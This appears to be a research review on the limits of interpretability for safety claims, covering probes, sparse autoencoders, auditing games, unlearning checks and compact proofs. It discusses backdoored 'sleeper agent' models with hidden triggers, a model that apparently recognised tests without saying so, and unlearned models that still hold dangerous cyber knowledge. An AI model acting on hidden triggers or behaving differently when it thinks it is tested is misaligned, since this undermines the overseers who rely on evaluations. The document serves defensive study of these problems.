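Suppose a circuit recovers 99% of a model's logit difference on average over 10,000 prompts. It might recover 99% on every prompt, or 100% on 9,900 prompts and nothing on the other 100. Recovery can also exceed 100%, so the same average could come from 103% on 9,800 prompts and −97% on 200. On those 200, the circuit's logit difference would favor the wrong answer by almost as much as the model's favors the right one.

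All three cases are good evidence that the circuit contributes to the behaviour, but they differ greatly as evidence that the model never does something else, because the 100 failures could be the only prompts containing a backdoor's trigger.

Testing more random prompts reveals only failures common enough to appear in the sample. If a circuit fails on 1% of prompts, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no failures. If n random prompts produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, the rate could still be 0.03%, or 300 failures in a million prompts. This bound applies only to prompts from the same distribution as the tests, and an attacker chooses prompts from a different one.

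### Explanations that fit only familiar inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, measured how well simplified versions of a model predict its behavior on new kinds of input. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of brackets, where each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. The sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. The models learned something close to a known algorithm, in which the first layer works out the nesting depth at each position and the second uses it to find the matching bracket.

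The models were always right on new sequences whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training. They were almost always right on unfamiliar patterns, and right about 75% of the time when the nesting was deeper than in training.

Friedman and colleagues simplified a model by keeping only the few directions along which the second layer's queries and keys varied most, a common way to make them readable. With four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns, but it often disagreed on unfamiliar ones, which the original still handled well. A version with eight directions did poorly at depths 11 and 12 in cases that the original got right. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the main directions capture coarse facts, such as whether the depth is odd or even, but miss finer ones that the model needs for unfamiliar sequences.

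Another simplification, in which the second layer gave all its attention to the highest-scoring position, had the opposite fault. It matched the original model on everything except deep nesting, where it did slightly better. Someone who relied on it would expect right answers in some cases where the original gives wrong ones, which is the more dangerous mistake in a safety assessment.

The researchers found a similar gap in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. When they simplified one attention head at a time, the model's predictions matched the original model's less often in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. The gap was largest for tasks that need precise attention, such as repeating a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one head, apparently an induction head, reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other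 languages. But the researchers found no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues to the right bracket.

These models are tiny, so the same percentages may not apply to a large language model. Still, the result undermines the common inference that an explanation that matches a model on ordinary data will also predict its behaviour in unusual situations. Fitting the simplification to more varied data might narrow the gap, but researchers would have to know which situations to include.

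### A detector can work without an explanation

Detection needs broad coverage but not a fine grain, as Google DeepMind researchers found when they compared two ways of spotting harmful requests. The simpler was a *linear probe*, which adds up a model's activations with weights learned from labelled examples:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot x + b$$

The other could use only a few SAE features. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had hoped that using a few meaningful features would make it less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training examples, so it would work better on new kinds of request.

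The probes were trained on 4,046 prompts to a chat version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters and tested on 3,850 prompts from other datasets. Some of the test prompts contained jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's safeguards) that were absent from the training data. Others looked harmful but were not, such as a request for synonyms of the main words in a dangerous question.

The linear probe was nearly perfect even on the new prompts. A single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. About 20 features fitted it well and worked on similar prompts, but did clearly worse on the new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one on the original activations, so the SAE had discarded relevant information.

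The features did help the researchers notice a flaw in the data. Harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods without SAEs could achieve similar results on this kind of problem too. After its own results and several other disappointing ones, the DeepMind team announced in March 2025 that it would give basic SAE research a lower priority.

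Smith and colleagues could not tell why the features did worse. The model might have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe combines many other concepts, or it might have one that the SAE failed to learn. This uncertainty matters little to someone who only wants to flag harmful requests, because they can judge a detector by its errors on realistic test prompts.

Readable units have an advantage when there are no labelled examples of the problem. Shone and Dunlap picked neurons as detectors of harmful text by looking at what activates them and what they contribute to the output. The neurons usually did better than searches for keywords or similar text, but not as well as classifiers trained on labelled data.

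A direction that detects a behaviour also may not control it. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models by pushing activations along one direction. They built the direction from the same six questions that Anthropic had used to make probes for "sleeper agents", models that misbehave only when a trigger is present. This worked no better than pushing along random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone defending against a hidden backdoor wouldn't know the trigger.

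### Auditing models with known secrets

In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden problem and other teams try to find it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes an early game in which several teams found the problem, some with help from interpretability tools. Shone and Dunlap have since run a larger test on 68 models, each a copy of a base model with a little extra training. Of these, 58 had a hidden behaviour, such as a false belief or a secret word that the model hinted at but would not reveal, and 10 were controls.

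The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, which examined each of the 58 models three times with each set of tools. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, gives the results:

| The auditor's tools | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Also steering along the direction that the extra training changed most | 61% |
| Also readings from individual neurons | 75% |

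One of the models would bring up Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs. The auditor with neuron readings still identified it in all three attempts. An auditor with only the model's outputs would have had to guess the trigger.

A success rate of 75% is useful for finding problems but much too low for ruling them out. If three audits were independent and each had a 25% chance of missing a problem, all three would miss it 1.6% of the time. But the same auditor with the same tools will probably overlook the same behaviour each time, so the real figure is likely to be higher.

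The test was also easier than a real audit in one respect. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in the altered model with the same neuron in the base model, which narrows the search to what the extra training changed. An outsider who receives only the finished model can't make this comparison, and the comparison may help less with behaviours the base model already had.

Developers now also use evidence from a model's internals before they release it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic used in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so it doesn't directly encourage descriptions that are faithful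 or even readable.

During the audit, some of the tool's descriptions indicated that Claude had recognised a situation as a test without saying so in its output. A model that recognises tests might behave differently in them. The researchers checked their findings with independent methods, which is important because the tool could produce a plausible but wrong description. In a separate benchmark, auditing agents with the tool investigated a deliberately misaligned model better than agents without it, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

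One well-supported example is enough to show that a model sometimes recognises tests. If a short description of the model's activation on another prompt doesn't mention a test, that is much weaker evidence that the model didn't recognise one, because the description can omit part of what the activation represents.

### Forgotten or hidden?

Safety work on dangerous knowledge already involves claims of absence. *Unlearning* methods train a model to forget how to do something harmful, and researchers often check the result with multiple-choice questions. Shone and Dunlap tested 23 unlearned models on WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 questions about cybersecurity. Some scored close to 25%, the expected score from guessing among four options.

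The researchers then removed the option letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. According to 凤凰网, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

Examining individual neurons helped show how the models' scores had fallen. Each model had about 460,000 neurons, and in several models, restoring a few dozen to their earlier state made some right answers rank first again. In some models, cybersecurity text worked like a backdoor trigger that disrupted the computation. In others, the right answer seemed to form in the middle layers, and the later layers suppressed it. Four unlearning methods did this by making neurons that respond to all text more active, typically by 3 to 50 times. For two other methods, K-FADE and CUT, removing one direction from the activations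 raised the share of questions where the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

The work disproved a claim of absence by establishing a claim of contribution, which is much easier than proving absence. A few dozen neurons are enough to show that knowledge remains in a model, even if nobody understands the rest of the model. The other nine models have passed one more test, but someone might still recover the knowledge another way. In a 2024 experiment by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger, retraining models on some of the supposedly forgotten facts restored 88% of their original accuracy on other facts that could not be inferred from the retraining set. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) likewise reports that models that seemed to have forgotten information could reveal it in response to different questions and strategic prompts.

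### How complete is complete enough?

In principle, someone could rule out a deceptive mechanism by listing everything in the model and checking that none of it is deceptive. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, two researchers debate what this would take, and one argues that an explanation of a large model needs to account for about 99% of its performance. That researcher roughly estimates that an explanation accounting for less than 98% of GPT-4's performance describes a model no better than GPT-3.5. Such an explanation could miss everything that made GPT-4 more capable, which is also where new dangers are most likely to be.

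The other participant replies that larger models are much better in a few important places rather than slightly better everywhere, so researchers might explain those places without reaching 99% overall. This participant also doubts that 99% is achievable, since models contain many heuristics that interact in messy ways, and ablations introduce their own errors. But the participant thinks that ruling out deception by listing all of a model's features would need something like 99.9%.

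Even an explanation that accounts for 99.9% of a model's performance might not be enough for a safety claim, because average performance is a poor measure of rare behaviour. Suppose a backdoor affects one token in a billion, and an explanation that omits it raises the loss at that token by 10. The average loss rises by only 0.00000001, so an explanation could account for 99.9999% of the model's performance and still miss the backdoor.

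Existing lists of features are far from complete. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so the list might cover 3% of them or less. The share of variance that a dictionary explains doesn't show how many features it has found. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

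These gaps make it hard to interpret a search that finds nothing. In his 2025 post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda asks how researchers who find no deceptive circuit could know that they hadn't missed one. Tom McGrath of Goodfire makes a similar point in ZURB's *You can see inside the model now you still can't trust it* and adds that an audit should ideally offer more of a guarantee.

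### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

A proof can guarantee that a model has a property, at least if the property is precisely defined. The obvious proof is to run the model on every possible input, but this is infeasible for a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, which has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of just 100 tokens. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used mechanistic explanations to write shorter proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

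"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to check them all and compare the result with what shorter proofs establish. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of inputs.

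The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, so 50 receives about 41 times as much attention as 47. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and the path that bypasses the attention head contributes very little.

To turn this explanation into a guarantee, the researchers write a program that takes the model's weights and calculates a minimum accuracy. They then prove mathematically that the program never overestimates the accuracy of any model of this type. The complete proof consists of that argument and a record of the program's run on the model in question. The explanation helps in two main ways:

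1. *Checking fewer inputs.* Because attention takes weighted averages, the model must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler ones. For (10, 50, 30, 20), these include (10, 50, 10, 20) and (30, 50, 30, 20), which have the same largest and last numbers but at most one other value. This leaves far fewer sequences to check.
2. *Grouping numbers together.* Numbers well below the largest receive little attention, so the program needn't check each one. It assumes that the head copies whichever of them would do the most harm. If the model is still right, it is right for the whole group.

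If the program can't establish that the model is right on a sequence, it counts the sequence as wrong. Gross and colleagues call this approach *pessimal ablation*, because it assumes the unexplained parts of the model take the values that would hurt performance most.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
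| Also group small numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also approximate two of the model's matrices | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the approximation error | 2²² | 0.0003% |

Checking only the simpler sequences takes about four million times less computation than running every input, and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Further shortcuts save much less computation and lower the guaranteed accuracy much more. The last two proofs use nearly the same explanation, but only one limits the approximation error tightly enough to give a useful guarantee rather than an empty one.

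Even the 95.31% guarantee leaves about 790,000 inputs on which the proof can't show that the model is right, although the model is wrong on only about 13,000. The guarantee also concerns average accuracy over all inputs, so it doesn't establish that any particular answer is right. A claim about every input in some set would require a proof that certifies each of them.

### Why small errors ruin the guarantee

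Part of the difficulty is that worst cases in different parts of a model may be incompatible. Suppose a score is the sum of two components, f and g. Both depend on a quantity y, and g also varies by up to 1 for other reasons:

| y | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 to 11 |
| 2 | 10 | −1 to 1 |

The lowest possible score is 9. A proof that takes the worst value of each component separately gets 0 − 1 = −1, because it combines f at y = 1 with g at y = 2, and y can't have both values at once. If researchers know that g depends mainly on y, they can first add g's average at each value of y to f, which gives 10 in both cases, and then subtract 1 for the remaining variation to get the correct answer of 9. In the real models, this trick raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with almost no extra computation.

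The trick needs a known pattern, and much of what an explanation leaves out has no pattern that anyone can find. The matrix that determines the attention scores in these models is almost perfectly simple, with a main component about 620 times larger than the next. But it is a product of several matrices, and when Gross and colleagues simplified each one separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

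Errors have more chances to grow in deeper networks. If each of 50 layers could enlarge an error by up to 20%, a worst-case proof would have to allow for about 9,000-fold growth, even if errors nearly always cancelled in practice. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens. Such estimates might work for larger models but, unlike proofs, could not rule out the existence of a bad input.

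Better explanations did lead to better guarantees. When proofs approximated the attention matrix by its main component, the guarantee was usually tighter for models in which that component was more dominant. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a general test of explanations that rewards both accuracy and simplicity. A tight guarantee is very strong evidence for an explanation. A loose one is harder to interpret, because the explanation may be wrong or may be right but leave errors that nobody knows how to bound.

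### Proofs about circuits

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verification software to prove properties of circuits in image models. One type of guarantee is that a circuit agrees with the full model throughout a continuous range of inputs, such as every image that differs from a given one by small changes in brightness. Another is that the two still agree when the activations outside the circuit take any value in a continuous range, rather than only the few values used in an ordinary patching test. A third is that the circuit is as small as possible, under one of several definitions. The resulting circuits had much stronger guarantees than those found by standard search methods.

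A guarantee of this kind would remove the doubt about untested inputs within the range it covers, but not about inputs outside that range, where a trigger might be. It would show only that the circuit and the model agree, so someone would still have to show that the circuit's behaviour is safe. That should be easier than checking the full model if the circuit is small enough. Language models present a further difficulty because text consists of separate tokens, and changing one can alter the meaning of a whole prompt.

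### Three views of what to expect

Amodei's April 2025 essay is the best-known statement of hope for the field. Amodei expected interpretability to become a reliable "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years, and wrote that Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems in its models by 2027. The essay mainly argues that interpretability has to mature before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful. It adds that a model's behaviour is unreliable evidence about whether the model is deceptive. For example, the outputs of the model with the 2027 trigger gave no sign of its hidden behaviour.

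Detecting most problems is a much more modest aim than others in the essay, such as systematically blocking all jailbreaks. The audits by Shone and Dunlap arguably come close to detecting most problems, though only for hidden behaviours that researchers had added on purpose. Blocking all jailbreaks requires a bound that holds for every prompt, and the work on compact proofs shows how difficult that is even for a one-layer model.

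A few weeks after Amodei, Nanda (2025) replied in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that no current approach, including interpretability, is likely to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligent systems. Nanda still considers interpretability worth investing in as one of several layers of defence. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Nanda has since concluded that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

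The value of another safety method depends on whether it misses the same problems as the others. If three methods each miss 20% of problems independently, only 0.8% of problems get past all three. If they all miss the same 20%, the second and third add nothing. Evidence from inside a model is attractive because it may reveal problems that the model's outputs do not.

One comment on Nanda's post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* is that people may need to convince others that a model is deceptive, as well as find out for themselves. Interpretability seems better suited to convincing others, because that only requires evidence that a particular mechanism contributes to the deception. Some researchers are more hopeful about ambitious interpretability too. Cammarata thinks most neurons are already readable, although a list of readable neurons would not by itself show what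 they do in unusual combinations.

Hendrycks and Hiscott reject the detailed approach itself in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that a model whose weights fill a terabyte is unlikely to have an explanation that fits in a paragraph. If it did, a much smaller model could probably do the same job. Compressing the model into something readable would lose the edge cases, where the risks often are. They also point to a long record of disappointments, including a neuron in the language model BERT whose apparent meaning vanished when researchers tried another dataset, and a circuit in Chinchilla that took months to study and worked less well after the task changed slightly. They recommend starting with patterns of activity across many neurons, as meteorologists start with weather systems instead of molecules.

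The argument about edge cases is strong against claims that something is absent from a model, and the experiments with bracket sequences support it. It is much weaker against claims that a mechanism contributes to a behaviour, because those don't require an explanation of the whole model. The linear probe also beat the SAE features at detecting harmful requests, which fits the preference for coarser methods.

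Their verdict that the returns had been "roughly nonexistent" holds up less well. In the 2026 audits, steering along one overall direction raised the success rate to 61%, and adding individual neurons raised it to 75%, so the finer analysis found problems that the coarser one had missed. Coarse methods can also miss edge cases. Hendrycks and Hiscott count unlearning among the achievements of their preferred approach, but most of the unlearning methods that Shone and Dunlap tested seem to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.
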